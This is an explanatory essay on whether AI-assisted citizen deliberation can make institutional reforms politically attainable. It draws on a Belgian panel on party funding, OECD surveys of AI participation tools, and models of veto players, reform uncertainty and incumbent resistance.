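# Can AI-assisted deliberation change which institutional reforms are politically attainable?

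## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI-assisted deliberation is group discussion of a public question in which software clusters the participants' opinions, summarises them, moderates the exchange, or drafts statements for the group to judge. Governments, parliaments and civic organisations already use such tools, mostly to collect advice on particular policies. Changing the rules of politics is harder. Many such changes have wide support but still fail because the people who would have to pass them benefit from the existing rules. Whether better discussion among citizens can alter that depends partly on the software, but much more on who can block the changes.

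### A Belgian panel on party funding

In 2023 six Belgian organisations, including the citizens' platform G1000, brought together sixty members of the public to discuss how the state funds political parties. G1000 wrote in *Citizens' debate 'We Need To Talk' gives citizens the floor* that the aim was to break a deadlock by taking the subject away from the parties. Parties were receiving more than €75 million a year in grants, or about €160 million including the salaries of parliamentary assistants. According to The Brussels Times' *Citizens assembly calls for reduction in political party financing*, the €75 million was twice the figure in Denmark, Germany or Sweden, and public subsidies made up 80% of party funding.

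The panel met for six days and agreed on 34 recommendations. According to the summary in G1000's *Citizens' panel We Need To Talk*, the citizens wanted rules on what parties may spend, limits on their savings and investments, outside control of their accounts, a somewhat smaller financial gap between large and small parties, and a lower threshold for new parties. Most of these changes would take money or freedom from the parties already in parliament or expose them to more competition, and only those parties could enact the changes.

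A committee of the Belgian Chamber asked every party to fill in a table with its position on each recommendation. It met to discuss the answers on 28 February 2024, just over three months before an election. Briers (2024), the committee's rapporteur, recorded the debate in *Financement des partis politiques* ("Financing of political parties"). A member of the governing coalition regretted that the coalition had reached no agreement. The N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party then in opposition, had left its table blank, and its speaker, Peter De Roover, complained that the governing parties had been negotiating among themselves. Sofie Merckx of the Workers' Party, who had offered votes for an alternative majority, said that nobody had contacted her and that she expected nothing to change.

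Self-interest may not explain all of this. De Roover also argued that funding should follow votes, since that applies the principle of one citizen, one vote, and that enforcing the panel's spending rules would take many inspectors. These arguments are reasonable but also convenient for a large party, and we can't tell from a parliamentary record whether principle or self-interest motivated them.

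Belgium did later freeze party grants. Belga News Agency's *Belgian parliaments freeze party funding indexation for 2025* reported that the grants would not rise with inflation for one year. Many parties had publicly called for cuts, but coalition talks on an overhaul had produced no agreement. In autumn 2025 a committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives examined an N-VA bill to keep the freeze in place until 2029, and in 2026 an N-VA member told a Chamber committee that the Chamber had approved it. De Roover had defended the same idea in the 2024 debate. A freeze lets inflation reduce the grants' real value, but it doesn't narrow the gap between large and small parties or let new ones in.

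### Whose consent the rules require

An *institutional reform* changes the rules that distribute political power or determine how decisions are made, such as an electoral system or a constitution. A *policy reform* changes what government does under the existing rules, such as how it regulates ride-hailing. Party funding reform counts as institutional here because funding affects who can compete for office.

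An *incumbent* is a politician, party, agency, firm or organised group that benefits from the present rules and has some power to defend them. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Incumbents are often veto players, but not always. In February 2024 the N-VA was an incumbent because it had spent more on social media in 2021 than any other party in Europe, and the panel wanted stricter rules on party communication. But it was in opposition, so it could not stop a bill the coalition agreed on. A constitutional court can be a veto player over a law even if its judges would lose nothing under it.

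A reform is *politically attainable* if it can win the agreement of everyone whose consent the existing rules require, and can survive afterwards. Public approval may help to win that consent but cannot replace it. De Roover said in the committee that everyone agreed party funding should come down, but that agreement did not turn any particular cut into law. The formal rules also do not always identify the veto players. The panel's proposals formally needed a majority of votes, but the coalition parties tried to settle the matter among themselves first. An opposition member, Maxime Prévot, accused them of wanting to avoid any majority that formed without them. If he was right, each coalition partner could veto the proposals, even though no statute gave it that power.

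Public participation does not normally change this arrangement. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the fullest survey of AI tools in the field, assumes that decisions remain with elected representatives. Citizens seem to expect little influence over those decisions. In a 2023 survey that the OECD cites, just over one in three people thought their government would change a policy if most of the public opposed it, and fewer than one in three expected it to adopt an opinion voiced in a public consultation. These figures measure expectations, and governments may be more responsive than people expect.

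A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people chosen by stratified lottery, a draw adjusted so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Its members hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar lottery-based forums have been held worldwide. They usually have 50 to 200 members, and the cost of venues, facilitators and members' time keeps them from being larger.

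That cost is the main reason for the interest in AI. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that software can prompt people to reflect before they post, condense thousands of contributions and keep discussion civil, all at little extra expense per participant. They say the software should make no judgements on anyone's behalf. They add that AI-assisted deliberation does not restructure representation, unlike schemes such as liquid democracy, in which voters pass their votes along chains of delegates. These limits are a sensible safeguard for participants, but they also leave every veto player with their veto, so any effect on attainability has to come through persuading or pressing them.

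### From agreement in a room to a rule that lasts

For AI-assisted deliberation to make a reform attainable, five things have to happen, roughly in order. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What would show it | The Belgian panel |
|---|---|---|
| Participants change their views or find agreement | Surveys before and after; votes on a shared text | Sixty people agreed on 34 recommendations |
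| The result reaches the wider public | Surveys of people who did not take part | The press covered the proposals |
| Actors with votes change position | Party programmes, public commitments, votes in committee | Parties stated positions; the coalition did not agree |
| The reform is enacted | A statute, a constitutional amendment, a new rule of procedure | A freeze on indexation, without the wider overhaul |
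| The reform lasts | The rule survives a change of government and attempts to dilute it | The freeze runs to 2029 |

Evidence that a tool helps at one link doesn't show that it helps at the next. For example, an experiment may show that a tool helps strangers agree without testing whether a party leader would care about that agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal has a 50% chance of passing each of the five links, provided it passed the one before. Its chance of passing all five is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A tool that raises the chance of agreement among participants from 50% to 90% lifts the total to 0.9 × 0.5⁴, which is under 6%. The gain would be much larger if agreement reached with the tool also improved the odds at later links, for instance because legislators found it harder to dismiss. Studies that stop when the discussion ends cannot detect such an effect.

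High participation does not by itself close the gap between recommendations and government action. In 2024 the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the federal interior ministry ran the Forum Against Fakes, which combined an assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens with online consultations on disinformation. The OECD reports that nearly 424,000 people took part and cast more than 1.5 million votes, and that the organisers presented 15 recommendations to the ministry. The number of participants does not indicate what the ministry then did with the recommendations.

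The order is not rigid either. A minister may act on an assembly's report that few voters have heard of, and a government that promises in advance to respond may change how seriously people take the discussion. The start of the chain also needs care. Chwalisz and colleagues describe organisers who give transcripts to a language model and present its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners told them that this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. Accepting a fluent summary is a weaker form of agreement than reaching the same conclusion through argument, and participants who merely accept it may defend it less stubbornly when a party objects.

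### What AI tools do in public participation now

The OECD gathered 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted them by the task the software performs. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a shorter policy brief on the same material, gives the number of cases for each task.

| Use | Cases | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | 15 | Clusters and summarises large amounts of text |
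| Virtual assistance | 9 | Answers questions through a chatbot |
| Translation | 8 | Lets people take part in their own language |
| Facilitation | 4 | Shares out speaking time, structures live discussion, looks for common ground |
| Simulation | 3 | Pictures the options, for instance a street closed to cars |
| Moderation | 3 | Filters spam, abuse and faked mass submissions |
| Transcription | 3 | Turns speech into text and text into speech |
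| Participation architecture | 3 | Runs whole platforms designed for constructive dialogue, such as the opinion-mapping tool Polis |
| Information development | 2 | Drafts and simplifies texts for officials or participants |

Sense-making, chatbots and translation account for 32 of the 50. Most of these tools save staff time or make it easier to take part, and many have little to do with deliberation. For example, the British government's Consult automatically finds the themes in responses to public consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Consult's developers estimate that using it everywhere would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. But the people who answer a consultation never meet, and they don't have to reply to each other's arguments.

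Facilitation and participation architecture come closer to deliberation, but together they make up only seven cases. In 2021, Chile's Senate helped organise a three-day online discussion of pensions and health care among 514 people. An automated facilitator called Alice allocated speaking time and encouraged quiet participants to join in. The OECD also classes experiments with AI mediators as facilitation. These mediators are language-model systems that draft statements meant to win the agreement of people who disagree.

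The OECD collected its cases by desk research and warns that they do not represent all uses of AI in participation, so the proportions are only a rough guide. It adds in its summary that most adoption is ad hoc or in pilots, with local government in the lead. It also says the literature agrees that neither AI nor any other digital technology can repair a participation process that is disconnected from policymaking. That judgement comes from earlier work, chiefly the OECD's own, and the cases do not test it because they were collected to classify tools. Software surely cannot oblige a government to listen, but it is less clear whether deliberation can make it politically damaging for a government not to listen, and the OECD's survey does not settle that question.

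### Why policy and institutional reform need separate scores

The published cases are worthwhile uses of AI, but their subjects are ordinary, and nearly all of them concern policy. Cambridge used AI to sort comments on a design code for its northern neighbourhoods. Lugano collected opinions on self-driving vehicles, Helsinki asked residents what to do with three streets in summer, and the Scottish government tested the AI tool Consult on a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

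The difference matters because institutional reform can threaten the legislators who vote on it. A vote on licensing cosmetic clinics may annoy clinic owners, who may have influence, but it does not change the rules under which the legislator won the seat. A vote on party funding or the electoral system may change them. Incumbents also resist policy reforms, sometimes very effectively, but with institutional reform the incumbent is often also the veto player. A government's willingness to adopt citizens' advice on streets is therefore weak evidence that it would adopt their advice on elections, and a success rate that pools the two would mostly reflect the policy cases because there are so many more of them.

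Each proposal has to be scored separately, because one process can produce both kinds. In Deschutes County, Oregon, an AI-supported assembly of 30 residents made 23 recommendations on youth homelessness, ranging from awareness campaigns to governance structures. Adopting the awareness campaigns would not show whether the county is ready to share authority.

A few of the OECD's examples did touch on institutions. France's Grand Débat of 2019, a national consultation that drew 1.9 million online submissions, had democracy and citizenship among its four themes. The Conference on the Future of Europe covered how the European Union makes decisions, among other topics. AI clustered the French submissions and translated between 24 languages for the European conference.

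## Why reforms that would benefit a majority get blocked

The Belgian parties stood to lose money, which helps explain their reluctance. A reform can also fail without a powerful opponent, if voters reject a change that most of them would have welcomed once it was in place. Economists and political scientists have modelled both situations and several others. Most of their models concern policy reforms such as lower tariffs or higher taxes, so applying them to elections or party funding takes some care.

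### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that rational voters can reject a reform that everyone knows will benefit a majority, if nobody can say in advance who some of the winners will be.

Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, later illustrated the argument with the example of a country with 100 voters. A reform would raise the incomes of 51 of them by five zlotys each and cut the incomes of the other 49 by one zloty each, for a net gain of (5 × 51) − (1 × 49) = 206 zlotys. If all voters knew which group they belonged to, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

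Now suppose that 49 voters know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 has the same chance of gaining, so each expects a change of [(5 × 2) − (1 × 49)] / 51, a loss of about 0.76 zlotys. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. It fails only because nobody knows which two of the 51 would gain, since no voter is short-sighted or afraid of risk and all agree on what the reform would do for the country as a whole.

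The original article gives a similar example in which 60% of the population work in an industry that the reform would shrink. A third of these workers would move to the growing industry and gain 0.2 each, and the rest would lose 0.2 each. On average they expect to lose 0.067, so they vote the reform down, although 60% of the whole population would have been better off. In the full model, the uncertainty comes from retraining, because workers find out how hard it is for them to change industries only after they have paid to prepare for the move.

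Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. In another of the article's examples, 70% of the population would lose a little from a reform and 30% would gain more. Most of the eventual losers vote for it because they might turn out to be winners. Once the reform is in place, people find out whether they gained or lost, and they can repeal it at the next vote. If they reject a reform, they never find out who would have gained, so they go on rejecting it. Repeated votes therefore favour the status quo. Voters who expect a later repeal may also see no point in paying for retraining, and so oppose the reform from the start.

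Ciccone disputed this last step in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004). A reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it, and those who move will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge beforehand. Some reforms that pass by mistake may therefore last. His objection concerns what happens after a reform has passed, so it doesn't affect the 100-voter example.

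Fernandez and Rodrik had trade liberalisation in mind. Authoritarian governments opened the economies of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, against the wishes of business. Business later became the strongest defender of the new policies. The model predicts this change, but it could also have happened because the firms that trade ruined were no longer around to oppose the policies. *What Drives Opposition to Economic Reforms?*, a study of privatisation in democratic India, also supports the model. It argues that uncertainty explains why voters oppose reforms in advance that they end up supporting.

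Some economists concluded that reformers should act quickly and seek agreement later. Rodrik cites Jeffrey Sachs, an adviser to the Polish government, who wrote that Poland reached consensus on many specifics only after three years of reform. The political scientist Adam Przeworski replied that technocrats make technical errors because they do not consult the people affected, and he blamed the Polish programme for neglecting the unemployed. Rodrik sympathised with Przeworski but suspected that most observers would side with Sachs.

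Deliberation can spread information that somebody already has, such as which regions depend on a protected industry. But individual workers can't learn from it how well they would adapt to a new industry if nobody knows that until they try.

### Small groups with large stakes

Even without uncertainty, a reform can fail if its opponents are better organised than its supporters. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy brings large gains to a few people and small losses to many, the few have good reason to fight for it, while each of the many would rather leave the work of opposing it to others, since they will share in any victory whether or not they helped.

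Belgium's grants to political parties total €75 million a year, which costs each of the country's 11.7 million residents about €6.40 and gives a dozen or so parties about €6 million each on average. A cut would save each resident only a fraction of that €6.40, so few people would campaign for one, while party treasurers will put much more time into defending several million euros.

*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) models how such groups turn their advantage into policy. Organised industries offer campaign contributions in return for tariffs. Politicians care about contributions and also about voters' welfare, because voters may throw them out. They maximise C + aW, where C is total contributions, W is the population's welfare in money terms, and a is the weight they give to welfare. If a is small, contributions can buy very damaging policies.

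Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in a test also titled *Protection for Sale*, estimated that weight from American trade policy in 1983. The pattern of protection was consistent with the model's basic predictions, but the government gave welfare 50 to 88 times as much weight as contributions. On the lower estimate, a lobby would have to offer more than $50 for every dollar of harm its tariff did to the country as a whole. Goldberg and Maggi called the figure surprisingly high. It suggests that campaign money alone is a weak explanation for very costly policies, at least in American trade at that time.

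The estimate has little bearing on institutional reform, however, because parties defending their own grants already have the votes and don't need to buy any.

Reforms also differ in how much the losers give up for a given benefit. Rodrik measures this by dividing the income a reform moves between groups by the net gain it produces. For removing a tariff, the ratio is roughly 1/(μεt), where t is the tariff rate, μ the share of imports in domestic consumption and ε the responsiveness of import demand to price. With a tariff of 50%, an import share of 20% and a responsiveness of 2, the ratio is 1/(0.2 × 2 × 0.5) = 5, so the reform moves five pesos from some people to others for every peso it adds to total income.

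Electoral reform probably looks worse on this measure. A parliament has a fixed number of seats, so one party can gain seats only if another loses them. The benefits, such as fairer representation or better laws, are harder to count and mostly go to people outside parliament.

### Agreement on the need, deadlock over the bill

Reform is sometimes delayed for years even though every organised group accepts that the present situation cannot continue. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained this delay as a war of attrition, a model biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up.

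In their version, two social groups agree that taxes must rise to stop public debt from growing. The group that gives in first pays more than half of the new taxes. Until then, the government covers its deficit partly by borrowing and partly by damaging means such as inflation, which hurts both groups. Each group knows how badly it suffers but not how badly the other does. It therefore waits as long as the expected gain from a little more delay exceeds the cost, where the expected gain is the chance that the other group gives in during that time multiplied by what the waiting group would then save.

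Suppose the total bill is 100, and the side that concedes first pays 70 while the other pays 30, so each saves 40 if the other gives in first. If waiting another month costs a side 2, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other side concedes that month is above 2/40, or 5%. Each month without a concession is evidence that the other side can bear the delay, and eventually the side that suffers more from it concedes. If the bill were split equally, neither side would gain by waiting, and both would settle at once. In Alesina and Drazen's model, a more unequal split, which they treat as a sign of a more polarised society, makes the expected delay longer.

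In the French budget crisis of the 1920s, right and left agreed that the deficit had to fall, but the right wanted proportional income taxes and indirect taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes. Raymond Poincaré ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled the one he had proposed in 1924. By then the right had consolidated its power, and the working class bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Israel's stabilisation programme of July 1985 likewise contained many measures that the government had earlier rejected.

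*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to stabilise their economies in a crisis, early in their term, when one party held a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. International Monetary Fund programmes had at most a weak effect.

Rodrik accepts that crises matter but warns that the usual claim that they lead to reform is almost impossible to refute. If a country in crisis hasn't reformed, one can always say that the crisis was not severe enough. His more specific explanation is that when inflation hurts nearly everyone, a government can combine the measures that end it with measures that groups would otherwise resist. In his tariff example, adding a stabilisation that raises all incomes by 10% lowers the ratio of redistribution to gain from five to well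 below one. He also objects that Alesina and Drazen treat the division of costs as fixed, whereas a government designing a reform can usually change it.

The Belgian deadlock over party funding had some features of a war of attrition, but waiting did the parties very little harm because they kept receiving their grants while they argued. A budget crisis, by contrast, hurts the negotiators along with everyone else. Without such harm, a group has no reason ever to give in, and many disputes over institutions probably lack it.

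### How many consents a change needs

In the war of attrition, the conflict ends when one side gives in. Many political systems instead require the agreement of several actors, any of whom can refuse. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory around these actors, whom he calls veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) uses them to compare presidential with parliamentary government, one chamber with two, and systems with few parties with those with many. The theory's main tool is the *winset*, the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, no change can pass, however popular it is.

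In a hypothetical one-dimensional example, a country fills 20% of its parliamentary seats in proportion to votes and the rest in single-member districts. Each veto player has a preferred percentage and accepts any change that brings the proportional share closer to it. Player A prefers 40%, which is 20 points above the status quo, so it accepts any share between 20% and 60%. The table adds the players one at a time.

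| Veto player | Preferred share | What the player accepts | What all players so far accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% to 60% | 20% to 60% |
| B | 70% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 60% |
| C | 25% | 20% to 30% | 20% to 30% |
| D | 10% | 0% to 20% | No change |

Giving B a veto doesn't change which reforms can pass, because B accepts everything that A accepts. The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to how hard reform is unless we also know what they want. Giving C a veto narrows the range sharply. If a citizens' assembly proposed 50%, A and B would accept it but C would block it, even though C would have accepted 28%. If D also has a veto, there is no proposal that all four would accept.

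In this example, the range of acceptable reforms also depends on the starting point. If the country had no proportional seats, D and the other three players would accept any share up to 20%, which would give them a wide choice of reforms.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) extended veto player theory to rules that require more than a simple majority. These rules matter particularly for institutional reform because constitutions often require them. In a chamber of 150 members, a two-thirds rule lets 51 members stop an amendment. The informal vetoes that coalition partners give each other can be even stricter. The Belgian government of February 2024 had seven parties, so a reform of party funding may have needed the consent of all seven.

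Veto player theory can explain why a reform was blocked only if the analyst knows what the players want. In a critical review, Ganghof (2003) called the common idea behind such theories simple: an actor with a veto will use it against policies that go against its interests. This is highly plausible, but it doesn't explain a veto if the analyst infers the interests from the veto itself. Motives matter for deliberation because a persuasive argument could win over a party that thinks a reform unworkable, but not one that the reform would hurt.

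Another objection, from an Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's work, is that a veto is a kind of property that its holder can trade for favours. In the example, A and B might offer C something else it wants, such as a ministry or a road. If such trades were always possible, any reform with large enough total benefits would pass, because the winners could compensate the losers and still benefit.

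### Why the winners cannot always pay the losers

This reasoning is a political version of an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase. If people can bargain freely and make binding agreements, they should carry out every change that increases the total benefit, and divide the gains so that nobody loses. Societies don't do this, so something must prevent the bargain.

In the 100-voter example, the 49 certain winners gain 245 zlotys between them, so they could afford to compensate the 51 doubtful voters. Giving each doubtful voter one zloty would cost 51 zlotys and turn each one's expected loss of 0.76 into an expected gain of 0.24. But the payment would come after the reform, when a majority of 51 voters would know that they had gained and could vote to keep the reform and cancel the compensation. Rodrik points out that the doubtful voters can foresee this, so they don't believe the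 promise.

A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because one side cannot make a believable promise to keep it once power has shifted. It is most serious when the reform itself shifts power between groups. Suppose a change would bring its supporters 30 a year and cost the ruling group 10. Paying the rulers 15 a year would leave both sides better off. After the change, however, the supporters would make the laws, and they would save 15 a year by stopping the payments. The new majority could overrule or reform any court the rulers appealed to. Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because the supporters may not have the money until the change produces it, and the rulers could take the payment and then refuse to give up power.

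Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that some governments resisted new technology because groups in power expected it to weaken them politically. Earlier writers had blamed groups that would lose income, such as craftsmen competing with machines. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that a group without power cannot block a change, while a group sure of keeping its power has no need to, because it can let the new industry grow and then tax it.

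Their model has a monopolist who controls the government and can pay a cost C to keep out a rival with a better technology. In slightly simplified notation, it blocks the rival if

(q − s)R + M − sG > C.

Here q is the monopolist's chance of keeping power if it blocks, and s is its chance if it doesn't. R is the revenue it can take from citizens while in power, M is the monopoly profit that blocking preserves, and G is the tax it could collect from the rival.

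For example, if R = 100, M = 10, G = 15 and C = 2, the left side for a monopolist who is certain to stay in power (q = s = 1) is 0 + 10 − 15 = −5. The monopolist lets the rival in, even though its own business will die. If instead q = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the left side is 30 + 10 − 9 = 31, and the monopolist blocks the rival. The economic stakes are the same in both cases. Of the 36-point difference between the two results, 30 points come from the drop in the chance of keeping power from 0.9 to 0.6.

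The main example is railways. In 1850 Russia had only 501 km of track and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km, while Germany had 5,856 km, Britain 9,797 km and the United States 14,518 km. Industry threatened the incomes of British landowners, but the House of Lords protected their political position, so they did not resist it. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, the elites feared that industry would threaten their rule. A finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I turned down railway lines because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". After Russia lost the Crimean War, the next tsar began a large building programme because backwardness had become a military danger.

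Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of these differences speculative, and five countries are few for a theory with this many parts. Germany also fits the theory only from the 1850s. Before then, according to historians the two cite in later work, Prussian landowners opposed industry in the east because they feared socialism.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) found that secure elites allow change because it doesn't threaten them, and that elites facing strong competition allow it because they are likely to lose power if they don't. Elites that are entrenched but afraid of being replaced block it. On this account, making a secure government slightly less secure could make it more resistant to reform, and only much stronger competition would make allowing reform in its interest.

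The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's prize in economics, summarised their research as a hierarchy in which political institutions influence economic institutions, which in turn affect economic outcomes. That is a reason to care about institutional reform, but most of the evidence above concerns emperors and landed aristocracies. The commitment problem is probably milder in established democracies, though it remains serious for parties that a reform might wipe out. A party that loses from a new funding law will still sit in the next parliament and may govern again, so it has some means of holding others to a bargain.

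Laboratory evidence supports the general mechanism. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas had participants bargain under rules that varied how far they could commit to their promises. Groups did better when participants could commit more, even when only some of them could and when committing meant handing over power. Participants in an experiment risk much less than a party leader does, but the result shows that people do fail to reach profitable deals when promises are not binding.

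### Parties and the rules that elected them

Electoral reform faces several of these obstacles at once, because the legislators who would vote on a new system won their seats under the current one.

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, all members come from single-member districts. Party A has 40% of the votes and 55 seats, party B has 35% and 38 seats, and party C has 25% and 7 seats. Under proportional representation they would have 40, 35 and 25 seats, so A would lose 15 and B would lose 3. Only C would gain, and it has just 7 of the 51 votes needed to pass the reform. A and B hold the other 93 seats and could block it even if most of their own voters preferred the proportional system.

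The political scientist Kenneth Benoit turned this reasoning into a general condition in *Models of Electoral System Change* (2004). An electoral system changes when, and only when, a group of parties has the power to adopt an alternative and each of them expects to win more seats under it. This explains why change is rare but possible. If party A expected its vote share to fall to 25% soon, it would start to see proportional representation as a way to protect its seats.

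Carles Boix had used a similar idea in *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999) to explain why many European countries adopted proportional representation in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Wider voting rights had brought large numbers of workers into the electorate, and socialist parties were growing. Where the older parties were similarly strong, they risked splitting the non-socialist vote and losing to the socialists, so they adopted proportional representation. Where one older party clearly dominated, non-socialist voters could unite behind it, and it kept the old rules. In Boix's account, established parties made the change mainly to limit their losses rather than to meet public demand for fairness.

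A recent example is Canada's Liberal Party, whose interests changed when it won. Its leader, Justin Trudeau, promised that the 2015 federal election would be the last under the existing voting system. The party then won 184 of the 338 seats with 39.5% of the vote, about 50 more seats than a strictly proportional system would have given it. In February 2017 the government abandoned the promise, saying that no consensus had emerged on a replacement. That was a fair description of public debate, but the government also had a reason not to seek a consensus, because it stood to lose those extra seats under a proportional system.

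Parties care about more than how many seats they win. Politicians may think one system is more legitimate than another, or fear looking self-serving. Individual members' interests can also differ from their party's. Even a party that would gain seats overall might have to redraw districts or choose candidates from lists, and its current members may not know which of them would keep their seats. They would be in the same position as the 51 doubtful voters, except that they would vote on the law directly.

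### A simple condition for blocking

Much of the reasoning about incumbents fits into one comparison. Let L be what an incumbent would lose if a reform passed, and V the value it places on holding office. Blocking the reform may annoy voters, and p is the extra chance of losing office that comes from blocking. The incumbent blocks if

L > pV.

With L = 10, V = 100 and p = 0.05, the incumbent expects to lose 5 if it blocks the reform and 10 if it doesn't, so it blocks. It would allow the reform only if p exceeded L/V, which is 0.10 here. The expected penalty from voters would have to more than double, or the incumbent's loss from the reform would have to fall by more than half.

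The condition is this reference's own shorthand and is much cruder than the models behind it. It most closely resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's inequality, with L replacing everything on the left side and the electoral penalty pV replacing C, their cost of blocking. In the illustration with the insecure monopolist, L would be 31. If V were 100, the incumbent would give way only if blocking added more than 31 percentage points to its chance of losing office, and few single issues have that large an effect in an election.

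Institutional reform is harder than this suggests, because what the incumbent stands to lose may be office itself. Suppose that a new electoral system would add r to the incumbent's chance of losing power and do it no other harm. Then L = rV, so the value of office cancels out and the incumbent blocks whenever r exceeds p. Making politicians care more about keeping their jobs would make them more responsive to voters on most policy reforms, but here it would increase their fear of the reform as much as their fear of the voters.

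The condition also assumes that only the incumbent can block the reform. With several veto players, each has its own threshold L/V, and the penalty must be large enough to overcome the highest one. If the thresholds are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, a penalty of 0.15 gets two of the players to accept the reform, but it still fails. Judges, senior officials and firms don't stand for election, so p is zero for them and the condition can't explain what would make them accept a reform. It also leaves out compensation, conviction and voters' uncertainty about their own gains.

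The value of p depends on the available parties as well as the voters. Voters can punish a party for blocking a reform only if they care enough to change their vote and have a better party to vote for. When all the large parties oppose a reform, p may be close to zero for each of them even if most people want the reform. Politicians also act on their own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong.

Finally, an incumbent can usually do something between blocking a reform and giving way. Suppose p rose to 0.15 for the reform above. Blocking would then have an expected cost of 15 and accepting the reform would cost 10, so under the condition the incumbent would give way. But if a weaker measure cost the incumbent only 2 and calmed enough voters to bring p down to 0.05, its total cost would be 2 + 5 = 7, and the incumbent would choose it instead. Belgium's freeze on party grants may have been a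 substitute of this kind.

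## How deliberation could make a blocked reform passable

Deliberation leaves every veto in place, so it can help a blocked reform only by changing what people know, what they want, what they expect others to do, or which proposals they can choose from. These changes address different obstacles.

| What deliberation might do | Obstacle it could remove | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people about gains and losses | Voters reject a reform that would benefit most of them | Somebody already knows the answer |
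| Put the options in a shared order | A majority wants change but can't settle on one option | People see the choice as a matter of degree |
| Reveal hidden support | Supporters stay silent because each feels alone | The hidden majority is real |
| Produce new proposals | Every known proposal hurts a veto player | A less harmful version exists |
| Make bargaining cheaper | Large groups can't organise or negotiate | All sides will keep the deal |
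| Give politicians cover | Politicians fear blame for supporting a reform | Voters trust the body that recommends it |

### Information and compensation

In the 100-voter example, a reform fails because 51 voters know that only two of them will gain, but not which two. If experts advising an assembly could identify those two and tell them, the two would vote with the 49 certain winners and the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

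Voters may also be wrong about the reform as a whole. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform* that Rodrik refused on principle to consider that voters systematically underestimate the benefits of reform. Suppose 12 of the 51 doubtful voters would gain, but all 51 believe only two would. Each voter's expected gain is actually [(5 × 12) − (1 × 39)] / 51, or about 0.41 zlotys. Once they learn the correct number, all 51 vote yes, although nobody knows which 12 will benefit. Discussion can probably correct this kind of error more easily, because experts can often estimate how many people will gain without knowing who they are.

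Information can also defeat a reform. In one example from Fernandez and Rodrik, voters pass a reform that would raise total income but hurt 70% of them. Telling the losers beforehand who they are would lead voters to reject it.

Electoral reform may often have this problem. Parties can estimate their seats under a new system by applying it to the votes from the last election, and better estimates would mostly confirm that the largest parties would lose seats. Ordinary voters have more to learn, but in most countries they don't vote on electoral laws.

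Another way to win over the doubtful voters is to promise them one zloty each in compensation, if they believe the promise will be kept. After the reform, two of them will have become winners, and they would like to keep their zloty. But the 49 certain winners can offer those two voters two zlotys each to vote for cancelling everyone else's payment. The cancellation then passes by 51 votes to 49, which cuts the bill from 51 zlotys to four and leaves the losers with nothing.

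A rule requiring a two-thirds majority to cancel the payments would protect them, because the winners have only 51 of the 67 votes they would need. An assembly could recommend such a rule, but the doubtful voters would still have to trust parliament to adopt it and keep it.

### Putting the options in one order

A reform can also fail when most people want a change but can't agree on which one. Suppose a parliament must choose between keeping its single-member districts, adopting a mixed system, or adopting a fully proportional one. Three groups of equal size rank the options as follows.

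| Group | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Districts, mixed, proportional | Unchanged |
| 2 | Mixed, proportional, districts | Unchanged |
| 3 | Proportional, districts, mixed | Proportional, mixed, districts |

Before the discussion, groups 1 and 3 prefer districts to the mixed system, groups 1 and 2 prefer the mixed system to the proportional one, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the proportional system to districts. Each option therefore loses to one of the others, two groups to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They give power to whoever decides the order of the votes. A chair who wants to keep the districts can hold the vote between the mixed and proportional systems first, because the mixed system will win and then lose to districts.

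Group 3 causes the cycle because it prefers both extremes to the compromise. Perhaps it thinks a mixed system would combine the faults of the other two. If discussion persuades its members to see the mixed system as a step towards proportionality, they will move it up to second place without changing their first choice. Everyone then judges the options along the same line, from least to most proportional, and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Social scientists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The mixed system now beats districts with the votes of groups 2 and 3, and the proportional system with those of groups 1 and 2, so the chair can't defeat it by changing the order.

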